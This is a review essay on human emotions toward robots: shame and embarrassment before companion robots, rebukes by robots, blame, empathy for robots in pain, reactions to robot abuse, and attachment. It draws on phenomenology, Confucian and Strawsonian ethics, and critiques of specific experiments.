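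Ferro draws on both phenomenology, the philosophical study of how things appear in experience, and experiments. In one experiment, by Schellen and colleagues, people who had been deceptive became more honest after iCub, a humanoid robot that resembles a child, made eye contact with them. In another, by Kelley and colleagues, a robot's gaze did not engage the right temporoparietal junction, a brain region involved in eye contact between people.

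A robot's gaze can therefore affect behaviour without producing the same brain response as a person's. Ferro takes such effects as signs that people recognise the robot as, to some extent, another subject like themselves. This is possible, but the participants who became more honest may instead have been thinking of the experimenters, or of people in general, when the robot's eyes met theirs. The experiment would then be evidence that they imagined a human audience, not that they believed the robot had a mind.

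### Robots that rebuke people

A woman being washed by a robot has to imagine what it thinks of her. Suppose instead that the robot tells her she was unfair to her sister and has broken her promise to apologise. Might she feel ashamed, and would the shame do her any good?

In *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships*, Elder (2023) considers such rebukes using Confucian ethics. Western philosophers and psychologists have often regarded shame as a destructive emotion that makes people defensive, but the Confucian philosopher Mengzi considered it the "sprout" of righteousness, a natural reaction that can develop into a virtue if people cultivate it. Cultivating it includes learning what to be ashamed of. According to the *Analects* of Confucius, people should be ashamed of failing to live up to their words, but not of poor clothes or poor food. By that standard, the woman has reason to be ashamed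 of breaking her promise, but not of needing help in the bath.

Elder builds on a 2020 paper in which Qin Zhu and colleagues argued that robots should be able to rebuke people. In one experiment they discussed, participants considered an immoral act, then saw a robot respond to a command to carry it out by asking only a practical question, such as which of two computers it should destroy. Participants inferred that the robot thought the act was permissible, and they came to find it more acceptable themselves. In related work, people liked robots better when their responses were proportionate to the wrong. Zhu and colleagues predicted that a robot's rebukes would work best within a long and affectionate relationship. A person might blush at the rebukes at first, and later learn to examine her conduct without them.

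Elder calls this prediction speculative. The results she describes are about what people thought permissible and how much they liked the robot, so they are not direct evidence that a robot's rebuke makes anyone ashamed.

Zhu and colleagues hoped that robots would help by causing shame, but in research on education and personal care, machines seem to help because they cause less of it. Students in writing classes often take a teacher's criticism personally and revise their drafts very little. They rewrote much more when the comments came from a computer program, and treated it as a game they could win. (Elder uses "robot" broadly enough to include such software.) Language students with an embodied robot tutor made more mistakes early on and improved significantly over the longer term, perhaps because they were less afraid of making mistakes in front of it. Elder also cites work suggesting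 that older people may prefer a robot's help with bathing and using the toilet because it leaves them feeling more dignified.

Elder considers several ways to reconcile these findings. Shame might be useful only for moral learning, but she finds this ad hoc without further argument. East Asians and North Americans might respond to shame differently, but the favourable results for rebukes came from participants in the United States. The writing students might have been defensive because they had poor relationships with their teachers. Elder thinks this may be part of the explanation, but the students also learned from machines they had no special affection for, so affection cannot be essential.

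Her own explanation is that a little shame can prompt reflection, but it is easy to cause too much, which makes people hide or defend themselves. Human critics often cause too much because people read hostility into small details of the critics' words and behavior. A robot can play a teacher or friend in outline, like a cartoon character, with too little detail for anyone to find malice in it.

Elder connects this with the philosopher Bongrae Seok's account of mature shame. In Seok's view, morally mature people measure themselves against their own ideals rather than feeling ashamed before whoever happens to be watching, but they still feel as though someone they respect were looking on. Elder suggests that a simplified robot could help people practise this kind of self-examination. The robot would stand in for an imagined observer, much as it would on Williams's account, and would not need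 opinions of its own.

This explanation fits both sets of results, but it may be too flexible, because researchers could call a robot enough like a person whenever its rebuke makes somebody ashamed and enough like a cartoon whenever its corrections don't. To avoid this, they would have to decide how person-like each robot was before seeing the results. Elder proposes experiments that could help, such as having more and less realistic robots deliver the same rebuke, or comparing a familiar robot with a new one, while measuring responses such as blushing.

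### Resentment and blame

The woman might also be angry with the robot for bringing up her sister. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson called emotions such as resentment and gratitude reactive attitudes, which people have in response to the good will, ill will or indifference that others show them. Guilt is a reactive attitude that a person has toward her own conduct. Someone with these attitudes takes the participant stance, in which she treats the other person as able to answer for what they do. Strawson contrasted this with the objective stance, in which she treats the other person as something to understand and manage. A nurse may take the objective stance toward a delirious patient who hits her, and feel pity or fear but no resentment.

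Philosophers disagree about whether shame is a reactive attitude. Fussi's *Williams's Defense of Shame as a Moral Emotion* examines the claim that it is an objective attitude, like disdain or disgust. But even if shame is a reactive attitude, it need not involve the same demands as resentment. A woman who resents somebody thinks they should have treated her better, but she can be ashamed in front of them without thinking they owe her anything.

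*Robots to Blame?* (2020) argues that blaming robots is both irrational and morally wrong. It holds that blaming a robot does not meet the rational conditions for blame or for related attitudes and practices, such as resentment, forgiveness and punishment. Strawson's account suggests why this might be so. If the woman blames her robot, she is calling on it to recognise what it did and answer for it, which makes little sense if it cannot understand her. Blaming it might also be wrong, for example if doing so let the company that programmed the robot escape criticism.

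Anger may be easier to justify than blame. Elizabeth Cargile Williams, in *Rage Against the Machine*, on the Blog of the APA, describes getting angry at a supermarket checkout that repeatedly misreads the weight of the shopping and locks the customer out as a possible thief. The real target of that anger may be the company. But the designers of a system like ChatGPT do not directly determine what it will say, and Cargile Williams thinks people can respond to the machine itself without being irrational. Its behaviour can express a pattern of values, such as indifference to the truth, even without ill will.

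Cargile Williams therefore proposes a third stance, between Strawson's two, in which people can appraise a machine and be personally involved with it without holding it fully responsible or giving it moral standing. This is compatible with much of the argument against blame. The woman may be angry at her robot's tactlessness, as long as she does not expect it to feel sorry.

Cargile Williams argues that today's machines are not full participants because they cannot reason with people about the norms that bind them both, or commit themselves to those norms. A later machine might be able to do both, which would make it a better candidate for blame but would not show that it could feel pain.

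### Judges and sufferers

A woman who feels ashamed in front of her robot treats it as something that can see her and form a view of her. If she winces when its arm gets caught in a door, she is responding to it as something that can suffer. Pitardi and colleagues' results on agency and embarrassment fit this distinction between the capacity to judge and the capacity to suffer.

The ability to suffer and the ability to judge others can exist separately. A newborn baby can suffer, and its parents can wrong it, but they do not cover up in front of it. A program that marks essays can give a student a crushing mark, but the student does not wrong the program by deleting it. Even if the companion robot forms an accurate opinion of the woman, we would need a further argument to show that she can wrong it.

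A follower of Sartre might reply that a real judge does more than deliver verdicts. On Sartre's account, the woman is ashamed because she has become an object for another consciousness, and a conscious robot might well be able to suffer too. But then her shame is fitting only if the robot is conscious. The man at the keyhole felt the look when nobody was in the corridor, so her shame does not establish that the robot is conscious.

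Guilt is more closely connected with moral status than shame is. Montes Sánchez reports that, for Bernard Williams, the internalized other is a witness in shame but a victim or a judge in guilt. If the woman snaps at her robot and feels guilty because she thinks she has hurt it, she is treating it as a victim, and therefore as something she can wrong. But she may instead feel guilty because she has her husband in mind as a judge, who would have told her off for shouting.

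## Empathy and vicarious embarrassment for robots

Suppose a woman lives with a companion robot and winces when its arm catches in a door and it emits a cry. If empathy is sharing or understanding what another feels, and the robot feels nothing, it is unclear what she is sharing or understanding. The same puzzle arises when she cringes because the robot has called a nurse by the wrong name, since a machine that can't be embarrassed hasn't lost face. She may react in both ways while knowing that the robot is a machine.

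### What people empathise with

In *Understanding A.I.*, Schmetkamp (2020) compares robots with characters in novels and films. A reader can follow Anna Karenina's despair, and even share some of it, without believing that Anna exists. Schmetkamp thinks readers do this by attending to a character's perspective, or how she perceives and evaluates her world. A robot has a perspective in a much more limited sense, in that it registers its surroundings, sorts what it registers and acts on the result. Because people can imagine the world from that perspective, Schmetkamp concludes that they can empathise with robots to some degree, even though robots have no emotions or conscious beliefs.

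Schmetkamp acknowledges that the comparison between robots and fictional characters is inexact. A film character cannot object to what viewers attribute to her, whereas a robot can insist that a patient take his medicine. Novelists also give their characters a history and an inner life, which most robots lack. The Hyodol doll is closer to a fictional character than most robots are, because its makers gave it the role of a grandchild who waits at home.

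If the comparison holds, the woman's wince can be fitting in the same way as sadness about Anna. It fits the pain that the robot portrays and implies nothing about whether the robot is in pain. Philosophers still disagree about whether emotions toward fictional characters are rational, and that disagreement would extend to robots. The two responses also begin differently, because a reader knows that she has opened a novel, while nothing marks the robot's cry as part of a story.

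According to the direct perception theory of empathy, held by phenomenologists such as Zahavi, people usually see a friend's sadness in her face and posture, without inferring it or imagining themselves in her place. On this view, the woman would respond to the robot's expressive behaviour much as she would to a neighbour who had trapped his hand, without needing a theory about robots or a story about this one.

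This theory describes the suddenness of a wince well, but it makes the puzzle harder. Schmetkamp explains that it assumes the other person really has the experience that people perceive in her face. If the theory is applied strictly to a robot without consciousness, the woman seems to see pain where there is none, so her empathy is not fitting. Schmetkamp's solution is to add imagination to perception, which is why she turns to fictional characters.

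Malinowska (2021), in *Can I Feel Your Pain?*, instead adjusts the definition of empathy. She starts with five conditions for one person to empathise with another:

- She is in a certain emotional or bodily state, and a cognitive one.
- Her emotional or bodily state is similar in kind to the other's.
- She came to be in it by observing, imagining or inferring the other's state.
- She is trying to understand the other's state.
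- She knows that the other is the source of her own.

Malinowska relaxes the second condition for robots. The person's state has to resemble the state that the robot's behaviour expresses, whether or not the robot is in that state. For example, some robots signal pain to dental students learning to drill teeth. A student who winces at the signal would count as empathising.

Malinowska defends this by noting that psychologists often study empathy with photographs of actors who are only pretending. If pretence ruled out empathy, psychologists would have to revise much of what they know about empathy. But these photographs are more like the false alarm in Sartre's corridor. The viewer is wrong that the actor is in pain at that moment, but right that people with such faces often are, and the actor is at least capable of feeling pain. If robots aren't conscious, no robot has ever felt what its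 face expresses. Malinowska's definition lets researchers use the word "empathy" consistently, but a feeling can meet the definition without being fitting.

She reports that other researchers regard empathy with robots as an illusion. They would say that the woman anthropomorphises the machine and then feels for a sufferer who does not exist. Her empathy would not be fitting as long as robots feel nothing, though she might be unable to help it. She might still wince after an engineer had explained the robot's circuits to her, just as two equal lines can still look unequal after someone has measured them.

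Against this view, Malinowska cites experiments by Avenanti and colleagues in which people watched needles enter either human bodies or tomatoes. Seeing a person pricked activated mirror neurons, which are active both when someone does or feels something and when she observes it in another. The tomatoes had no such effect. Studies of people watching violence against robots have found responses more like those to humans than those to tomatoes. Scientists still disagree about what mirror neurons do. Even if these neurons contribute to empathy, this evidence would not refute the illusion view, because a convincing illusion of pain should affect the brain in much the same way as the sight of real pain.

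### Shape, movement and a name

Whichever account is right, people feel more for some robots than for others. Malinowska divides the causes into biological factors and socio-cognitive factors, which are what people have learned and believe. The biological factors include a tendency to anthropomorphise things that have a human or animal shape or that move by themselves, especially if they move like animals. People react even more strongly to robots that seem fragile.

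People also tend to feel less empathy for members of other groups, whom they find harder to tell apart. Malinowska thinks this applies to empathy for robots too, and she considers a sense of belonging to the same group one of the most important influences on it. In one experiment, German participants responded more positively to a robot with a common German name than to one with a foreign-sounding name, and considered it more human. A robot in a shopping centre, by contrast, may seem to be just one of "them". Most of the research behind this explanation is about how people treat one another, so applying it to robots is still tentative.

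The socio-cognitive factors include general beliefs about robots and knowledge of a particular robot. Malinowska cites research in which Japanese children treated more objects as animate than North American children did. She connects this difference partly with the Shinto belief that all things have a life energy.

Knowing something about an individual robot seems to make people more reluctant to harm it. Kate Darling, a specialist in human-robot interaction, and her colleagues asked people to hit a HEXBUG, a small robotic insect, with a hammer. Some participants first heard a short life story, in which the robot was called Frank, liked red best and had spent months in the lab. They hesitated for a long time before destroying it. The robot's price alone cannot explain the effect, because the story did not make it more expensive. But participants may have inferred from the story that the experimenters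 were fond of Frank. Hearing a few sentences about a robot is also very different from living with one for years, and only a comparison of owners with strangers could show whether those years have a similar effect.

### Distress, belief and readiness to help

Researchers who measure empathy with robots may be measuring distress at a scene, belief that the robot suffers, or readiness to help it, which is closer to sympathy. A person can have one of these without another. Someone may look away from an operation in a film without believing that the actor is in pain, and a vet may treat a dog she knows is suffering without feeling any distress.

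Definitions of empathy in this field do not keep belief, feeling and concern apart. The systematic review *Is it possible for people to develop a sense of empathy* (Morgante, Susinna and colleagues, 2024) defines empathy with robots as a cognitive capacity to perceive them as having emotional and psychological states, which is close to a belief about robots. *Empathy for and From Embodied Robots* (2025), a review by the psychologist Daryl Cameron, the engineer Alan Wagner and four colleagues, describes it as sharing experiences and feeling compassion, which covers both a feeling and a concern for the robot's good. This second review separates the question of how people empathise with robots from the question of whether it makes sense to do so. There is now a good deal of research on the first question, but even a complete answer to it would leave the second open.

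### Brain responses to robots in pain

Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 15 students, 12 of them men. The students looked at 56 photographs of a human or robot hand, taken from the viewpoint of the hand's owner. Half showed an everyday accident, such as a knife cutting a finger. In the rest, the knife or similar object was a short distance from the hand. Each photograph appeared for half a second, and the students saw the whole set eight times.

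The researchers examined the P3, a wave of brain activity that, in this experiment, ran from about 350 to 650 milliseconds after a photograph appeared. Earlier studies had found a larger P3 when people saw others in painful situations. In the second half of the wave, the P3 was larger for painful photographs whether the hand was human or robotic (p < 0.001). In the first half, pain made a significant difference with the human hand (p = 0.018) but not with the robot hand (p = 0.38). Suzuki and colleagues suggested that people find it harder to take a robot's perspective, so this part of the process starts more weakly.

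The evidence for this difference is weak. A significant result for one hand and a non-significant result for the other do not show that the two differ, and the direct test of the difference was not significant (p = 0.079), as the researchers acknowledged. The robot hand was also larger than the human one and had less colour contrast, and in a separate test people took longer to judge whether it was in a painful situation.

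The similarity between responses to the human and robot hands is also difficult to interpret. Suzuki and colleagues mixed in extra photographs that the students had to classify as painful or not, to keep their attention on pain. The P3 response to pain shrinks when people aren't attending to pain, so part of the response may have come from recognising that a picture showed an injury, which people could do with a robot hand without feeling anything for the robot. The robot hand also had the same basic shape as a human hand, and a gripper without fingers might have produced a weaker response.

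Afterwards, the students rated, on a scale of about 0 to 100, how much pain the owner of each hand supposedly felt and how unpleasant they found the picture. Both ratings were higher for the painful photographs, and the increase was larger for the human hand. The unpleasantness rating measures the students' distress. The pain rating is closer to a measure of belief, but a student could rate a robot's supposed pain without believing that it felt any.

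In 2014, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues compared reactions to violence against people and robots using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow in the brain. Participants watched videos of someone being friendly or violent toward a person, a robot resembling a baby dinosaur or, for comparison, an inanimate object. According to Suzuki and colleagues, activity in the right side of the limbic system, a set of brain regions involved in emotion, was significantly higher when the victim of the violence was a person. The difference might reflect the participants' knowledge that the dinosaur was a machine, or it might reflect the robot's animal shape. Separating the two explanations would require a video of someone mistreating a real animal.

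*Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain* (Chin, Haring and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of faces. Thirty-nine students saw ten human and ten robot faces, either untouched or with an edited-in needle piercing the skin or casing. They rated each face's pain from 1 to 5 while sensors on the forehead measured blood oxygen in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in understanding other minds and regulating emotion. The students rated human faces as being in more pain than robot faces both with and without the needle, and the needle raised the ratings by about the same amount for both. The ratings are therefore not evidence that the students thought a needle hurt a person more than a robot.

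The researchers found no difference between the brain's responses to human and robot faces, but they also found no difference between its responses to faces with and without a needle. If the measurements could not detect a response to human pain, they cannot show that the response to robot pain was the same.

Students who scored higher for personal distress, which is anxiety about oneself in tense situations, had more activity in part of the left prefrontal cortex when they saw a pierced face, whether human or robotic, and less when they saw an untouched one. Chin and colleagues suggested that these students were working harder to suppress their discomfort. Scores for concern about other people had no such association. At least some of what researchers record in such experiments may therefore be the viewer's own unease, which the viewer could relieve by looking away.

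The researchers had used an online survey of 63 adults to help choose their pictures. Respondents described in single words what each face was feeling. "Pain" was the most common word for pierced faces of both kinds, and "fear" was more common for the robots (101 times against 60). But the instructions asked people to name the robot's feelings, which made it hard to say that it had none. Perhaps "broken", used 35 times for the pierced robots, was a way to say this.

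### Embarrassment on a robot's behalf

Research on empathy with robots usually concerns pain, but *Empathic embarrassment towards non-human agents in virtual environments* (Hapuarachchi, Higashihata and colleagues, 2023) examines embarrassment. Its 24 participants, 22 of them men, had an average age of 22. They wore virtual-reality headsets and watched a human or a humanoid robot among a crowd of virtual people. In the embarrassing scenes, the character walked into an automatic door before it opened, stumbled in a crowded place, dozed off in class, or danced badly in front of an audience. In the ordinary versions, it waited for the door, picked something up, raised its hand, or danced just as badly in an empty space.

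After each scene, participants rated their own feeling and the character's on a scale from −3 (extremely embarrassing) to 3 (extremely proud). They reported feeling more embarrassed themselves after the mishaps than after the ordinary scenes (p = 0.003), and more embarrassed with the human than with the robot (p = 0.009). The effect of the mishaps did not detectably differ between the two characters (p = 0.78). One statement in the paper's discussion, that participants' own embarrassment did not differ between the human and the robot, contradicts its results.

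Participants also rated the robot itself as more embarrassed after a mishap, but mishaps raised this rating much more for the human character (p < 0.001). Participants' own cringing increased by a similar amount for both, though with only 24 people, the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, one would expect these results if vicarious embarrassment depends only partly on what people think the other is feeling.

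Hapuarachchi and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion. They argue that an observer who is embarrassed for someone must infer that the person knows others are watching and is evaluating himself. People who cringe for a robot would then be assuming that it is self-conscious to some degree. But people also cringe for those who are enjoying themselves. The colleagues of Goldie's drunken singer might have squirmed while he was still happily on the table. Since he felt no embarrassment until the next morning, they would have been responding to his situation rather than sharing his feeling. Someone who cringes for a robot may likewise be responding to a situation that would embarrass a person.

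On that reading, vicarious embarrassment for a robot could be fitting even if the robot feels nothing, provided that it can be in an embarrassing position. The singer can be in one because he has a reputation among his colleagues and will care about it later. A robot may have a kind of reputation, since a nurse can think it clumsy, but if it will never care what she thinks, it probably has nothing to lose.

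The researchers also recorded skin conductance, with usable data from 17 participants. It tended to rise more when the human had a mishap than when the robot did (p = 0.055), but no difference was statistically significant, so the evidence for embarrassment on the robot's behalf comes from the ratings. One of the four scenes did not work as intended, because participants did not rate dancing in front of a crowd as reliably more embarrassing than dancing alone. In a second experiment, 24 men found the embarrassing scenes less plausible with the robot than with the human, which may explain part of the difference in responses to the two.

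One advantage of the experiment over everyday cases is that nobody owned the virtual robot, so participants had no reason to worry, as an owner might, about what its behaviour implied about them.

### Videos of people abusing robots

In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed each of 201 adults (average age 44) one of three videos lasting about 35 seconds. In the first, a person broke off the legs of a six-legged robot, which the researchers called Spider, one by one. In the second, people kicked and pushed a two-legged robot, Two-Foot, until it fell over. In the third, people hit, shoved and taunted a more human-like robot made by Unitree. Participants answered questions about the robot and their emotions, and software scanned their faces through their webcams for signs of anger.

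| Mean per participant | Spider | Two-Foot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|
| How human the robot seemed | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.76 |
| Self-reported anger | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Self-reported guilt | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Brief angry facial expressions | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

People reported significantly more anger about the abuse of Two-Foot and the Unitree robot than of Spider. The paper's text reports the same for guilt, but in its table only the difference between Two-Foot and Spider was significant at the usual threshold. The facial data are less impressive than they look, because an average of 0.42 means that fewer than half of Two-Foot's viewers showed even one brief angry expression.

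Participants also found Two-Foot the eeriest of the robots. According to the uncanny valley hypothesis, people are repelled by machines that look almost but not quite human, and Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether this would make them care less about abuse. They found no sign that it did. They concluded that a more human-like design leads people to protect a robot, but the type of abuse also varied between the videos, which showed legs being broken off, kicking and taunting. Taunting makes little sense unless the abuser is treating the robot as someone. A better test would show the same person giving each robot the same kick. The paper also describes the Unitree robot as humanoid in one place and as four-legged and animal-like in another.

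In written comments, one viewer thought that the people in the video wanted to see whether Spider would adapt to shorter legs, while another admitted, "I did irrationally feel bad for it." This latter viewer was distressed, as someone under an illusion might be, but did not think the distress was justified. Viewers of Two-Foot more often described the scene as bullying, and one imagined a small child as the victim.

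Some of the strongest feelings were about the people in the videos. A viewer of the Unitree robot found the scene "sad and disgusting", and another felt awful for the robot and "ashamed to be a part of the human race". She was ashamed of what other people had done, as someone can be ashamed of their relatives or country, whereas the shame in the bathing case was felt before the robot or about being fond of one. Her shame may be fitting if the abusers' behaviour was disgraceful, and many viewers thought it was, because of what it revealed about the abusers' characters. One wrote that a person who wants to mistreat a robot would probably want to mistreat people too. Whether or not that is true, someone can believe it and also believe that the robot felt nothing.

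This makes the guilt scores hard to interpret, because they combined ratings of "guilty" and "ashamed". Yang and colleagues took the scores to measure people's discomfort at watching passively, though nobody could have intervened in a recording. A high score might come from someone who felt she had let the robot down, and so treated it as a victim, or from someone who was ashamed of its attackers without treating it as a victim.

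Viewers also disagreed about whether the law should protect robots. Some said property law was enough for Spider, while others thought the Unitree robot should have a right to exist, and one compared it to a toaster. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used the same three robots and the same number of participants. It found that how human-like a robot was affected whether people gave it moral consideration at all, while people's broader moral outlook affected how they reasoned about it. Those with less progressive views tended to judge the abusers' characters, while those with more progressive views thought more about the future.

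### Sparing and saving robots

People can feel sorry for a robot without being willing to help it, so researchers have also looked at what people would do for one. *Feeling with a robot* describes an experiment in which participants watched 30-second films of people shouting at or pushing various robots, from a vacuum cleaner to Alice, an adult-sized android. Participants said how sorry they felt for each robot and which one they would save in an earthquake. They felt more empathy with the human-like robots. The earthquake question comes closer to measuring willingness to help, but the situation was imaginary, and people might save an android because it looks expensive.

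Darling put people in a more realistic situation. Malinowska recounts that Darling gave each of several groups a Pleo, a robotic baby dinosaur that cries out and struggles when someone holds it upside down. After an hour of play, Darling asked them to attack it with an axe. Everyone refused, and nobody would destroy another group's Pleo to save their own. One person volunteered only after Darling said she would otherwise have all the dinosaurs destroyed, and everyone fell silent after the blow.

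The participants were clearly reluctant, but their reasons are less clear. They may have felt for the dinosaur, disliked breaking an appealing toy, or not wanted the others to see them do it. There was no comparison group with, say, a radio-controlled car. Refusing to harm something is also less demanding than helping it.

Malinowska cites reports that some soldiers became so attached to the robots they used on the front line that they risked their lives to save them. The reports are evidence that people will sometimes accept serious risks for a robot, but the soldiers need not have believed that the robots could suffer. Military robots are useful, and a soldier may also feel loyal to a machine that has protected his unit.

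Strangers, however, sometimes attack robots. *Daryl Cameron video on human empathy and robots*, from SSRI, a research institute at Penn State, describes how people in Philadelphia beat up HitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot, and about a decade later kicked over and vandalised a delivery robot. Many people were shocked when they heard about the attack on HitchBOT.

The strength of people's pity may affect whether they help. In research by Kossowska and colleagues, which Malinowska also cites, people decided whether to give money to someone in need. Those who felt a strong desire to help gave even when they learned it would not be effective. Information about effectiveness influenced people mainly when their desire to help was weaker. If the same is true of robots, reminding people that a machine cannot suffer should discourage those who feel only a little sorry for it from helping, but have much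 less influence on those who feel the most pity.

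## How attachment changes these emotions

The soldiers who risked their lives for their robots had worked with them in the field, but nearly everyone in the experiments on embarrassment and empathy had just met a robot or had only seen one on a screen. Someone who has lived with a companion robot for two years may be more or less embarrassed in front of it than those participants were, or embarrassed about different things. To find out, researchers first have to distinguish people who are attached to a robot from people who merely like it.

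### Measuring attachment

In the laboratory, researchers look for quick signs of attachment to a robot, such as how likeable people say it is or how reluctant they are to harm it. The surest test would be to follow a household for months and then take the robot away, but that would be slow, expensive and unkind to the household.

In the doctoral thesis *Human—Robot Companionship*, Riddoch (2021) reported a lack of evidence-based measures of attachment to robots and therefore combined several methods. In an experiment with 77 people aged 18 to 83, the shoulder lights of a Pepper robot flashed either in time with the participant's heartbeat or 20% more slowly. In earlier research, people had liked others more after moving in time with them, and Riddoch expected the matching lights to have a similar effect. Participants rated how likeable Pepper was and did a reaction-time task meant to reveal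 whether they treated its gaze as a social cue. The experimenter also asked them to hit Pepper with a mallet and measured how long they hesitated before agreeing.

The matching lights made no difference on any of these measures. Either the lights had not brought people closer to the robot, or the measures could not detect that they had. Interviews with the participants gave Riddoch reason to doubt the measures. Other researchers had suggested that people hesitate to hit a robot because they see it as sentient, but these participants gave many different reasons. In principle, a person might hesitate because she pities the robot, because it looks expensive, or because she suspects a trick. Riddoch also questioned the likeability scale for being too broad, and a visitor can indeed find Pepper charming without feeling close to it.

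Riddoch later asked 153 dog owners which of their dogs' behaviours mattered most to their bond. The answers included physical affection, staying close, shared activities and predictability. A similar list for robots would at least concern everyday life with them, though it would describe what helps a bond form rather than how strong it is.

### Switching robots off and taking them away

People can talk about a robot as if it had died even if they were never attached to it. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) had 40 students sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial robotic arm leaned and nodded as though it were following their work. They then asked each student to switch the arm off, supposedly to stop it overheating. For half of the students, all the arm's motors cut out at once, as robots' motors usually do. For the other half, the arm slowly folded in on itself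 before shutting down.

When the arm's motors cut out at once, 17 of the 20 students described it in negative terms, such as "dying" or "lifeless". Only 3 of the 20 who watched the arm fold up did so, and most of the others described it neutrally, for example as going to sleep. Both groups had spent the same two minutes with the arm, so the difference came from how it moved at the end. The students who saw it collapse also found it slightly less likeable (3.49 against 3.84). A researcher who interpreted these descriptions as grief would overestimate how attached people are.

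Owners' behaviour is better evidence. Oberlender and Erel summarise interviews by Kamino and colleagues with robot owners and with companies that sell and repair robots. Owners called repairs "treatment" and "hospitalization". Companies updated owners on the repairs and offered funeral services for robots they could not repair. An owner who waits to get her own robot back when she could buy another acts as though that particular robot matters to her, although repairing it may also be cheaper.

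Researchers in Japan placed a humanoid robot in the homes of 13 older people with cognitive decline who lived alone (Yamazaki, Nishio and colleagues, 2023, *Long-term effect of the absence of a companion robot on older adults*). The participants could talk to the robot whenever they liked for one to four months, after which the researchers removed it. Questionnaires indicated that the participants remained closely attached to the robot after its removal. In interviews, they described feeling lonely and distressed, but also said the relationship was meaningful and they were glad to have the memories.

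The participants' distress at missing the robot fits the definition of attachment much better than hesitation about hitting one with a mallet does. But the study was a small pilot, and someone who lives alone might also miss a radio or a weekly visitor. The distress was also about the participants' own loneliness, and missing a robot is different from feeling sorry for it, so the study is not evidence that attachment increases empathy.

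Spending more time with a robot does not necessarily make people more attached to it. Yamazaki and colleagues describe an experiment in which Maris and colleagues had 14 older adults meet Pepper twice a week for four weeks. The researchers expected attachment to grow, but it did not change significantly. Two participants became highly attached and stayed that way. Years of ownership are therefore a poor measure of attachment, because one person may have grown fond of a robot that another has only got used to.

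### Three hypotheses

The **familiarity hypothesis** is that embarrassment fades with time, as it does between spouses. One reason to expect this, on the social evaluation model, is that the woman in the bath should worry less about being judged after two years without an unkind remark from her robot. She should be more at ease with it than with a new, identical robot. Some of this ease might come from getting used to being naked in front of any machine, rather than from affection.

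Under the **audience hypothesis**, attachment makes the robot an observer whose opinion matters to the woman. Bernard Williams thought that people are ashamed before those they respect, and Zhu and colleagues expected a robot's rebukes to work best within an affectionate relationship. If attachment has this effect in general, she should cover herself more quickly in front of her own robot than the new one, and be more ashamed if her own robot catches her in a lie.

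The **split hypothesis** is that attachment reduces bodily embarrassment but increases the shame of letting the robot down. In a marriage, for example, a woman may undress in front of her husband without embarrassment but be more ashamed of lying to him than to a stranger. If the hypothesis is right, she would also be comfortable bathing in front of her robot but ashamed to tell it that she hadn't phoned her sister as promised.

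Attachment alone does not seem to make people treat a companion as an audience. Many people love their dogs and undress in front of them without embarrassment, presumably because they do not think a dog has an opinion of their bodies. The audience hypothesis is therefore plausible only for owners who also at least half believe that the robot forms opinions. But people can feel they have let a dog down by forgetting its walk. That feeling is closer to guilt than to shame, and it requires only that the dog was waiting. A Hyodol user's guilt about leaving her doll alone may be of the same kind.

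Attachment might also increase or reduce empathy. People would presumably feel more for a robot they love, just as participants hesitated to strike Frank, the robotic insect with a life story. But owners also learn what a robot's noises mean. An owner whose robot whimpers every evening when its battery runs low may wince less at the sound than a visitor would.

### Ten conversations with Pepper

Laban, Kappas and colleagues (2023), in *Building Long-Term Human–Robot Relationships*, examined how people's behaviour toward a robot changes as they get to know it. Thirty-nine adults in Britain, nearly all with no previous experience of robots, had ten video calls with the robot Pepper over five weeks. In each call, Pepper greeted the participant, asked three questions about everyday matters such as work, friends or health, and gave brief replies such as "I am sorry to hear that". From the second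 call on, it used the participant's name. An experimenter chose Pepper's lines, a setup known as the Wizard of Oz method.

People told Pepper more as the weeks went by. On average, each session added about two seconds and five words to an answer, so by the tenth session answers were about 19 seconds and 45 words longer than in the first. The researchers randomized the order of topics, so the increase was not due to more personal questions coming later. Participants also found Pepper increasingly friendly and comforting, and reported feeling less lonely.

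Participants rated Pepper's agency about one point higher with each session on a scale from 0 to 100, and its capacity for experience nearly two points higher. These increases were small compared with the differences between participants, some of whom gave Pepper far higher ratings than others throughout.

The familiarity hypothesis would predict the longer answers if people held back at first because they were embarrassed. However, the questions were meant to be non-sensitive, and participants may have talked more simply because they had learned how the calls worked. Laban and colleagues report no measure of shame, embarrassment or attachment. Talking more freely also fits the audience hypothesis, because people often confide most in the friends whose opinion they value most.

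The agency ratings are a reason for caution about the familiarity hypothesis. In Pitardi and colleagues' pharmacy study, people who attributed more agency to the pharmacist expected to be more embarrassed. If that holds over time, people should have become more embarrassed in front of Pepper as they got to know it, unless growing trust outweighed the effect. The effect would have been small, because ratings of Pepper's agency rose by only about nine points out of 100 over the whole study.

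These ratings also help interpret the familiarity hypothesis. An owner might become less embarrassed because she trusts the robot not to judge her, or because its novelty has worn off and she now treats it as an appliance. Laban and colleagues cite earlier research in which people came to see robots as less social after discovering the robots' limits. Their own participants came to see Pepper as more social, so if any embarrassment did fade, it probably wasn't because they had begun to treat the robot as an appliance.

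That outcome is not inevitable. Laban and colleagues describe a study by Croes and Antheunis in which people talked seven times over three weeks to Mitsuku, a chatbot without a body. The participants found it predictable after the first conversation, and their feelings of friendship declined. Researchers cannot test any of the hypotheses about attachment with a robot whose user loses interest in it.

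*Opening Up to Social Robots* (Laban, Kappas and colleagues, 2023), a second analysis of the Pepper conversations, reports that people gave longer answers when they found Pepper's responses comforting, and when they were in a low mood, lonely or stressed. More introverted participants also said more. Laban and colleagues suggest that fear of shame and stigma stops people from confiding in one another, and that robots can help because they do not judge. This is plausible, but the researchers did not ask participants whether they felt judged. It is also unclear whether finding Pepper comforting made people talk more, or the reverse.

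In *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* (2025), the group repeated the experiment with informal caregivers, who look after a relative or friend. The caregivers also confided more in Pepper over the ten sessions and increasingly saw it as social, competent and comforting. They felt less lonely and stressed, and by the end they were more accepting of their caring role and blamed other people less. The replication makes it less likely that the earlier increase in disclosure was due to chance. It does not make disclosure a better measure of embarrassment, and the caregivers may still have blamed themselves.

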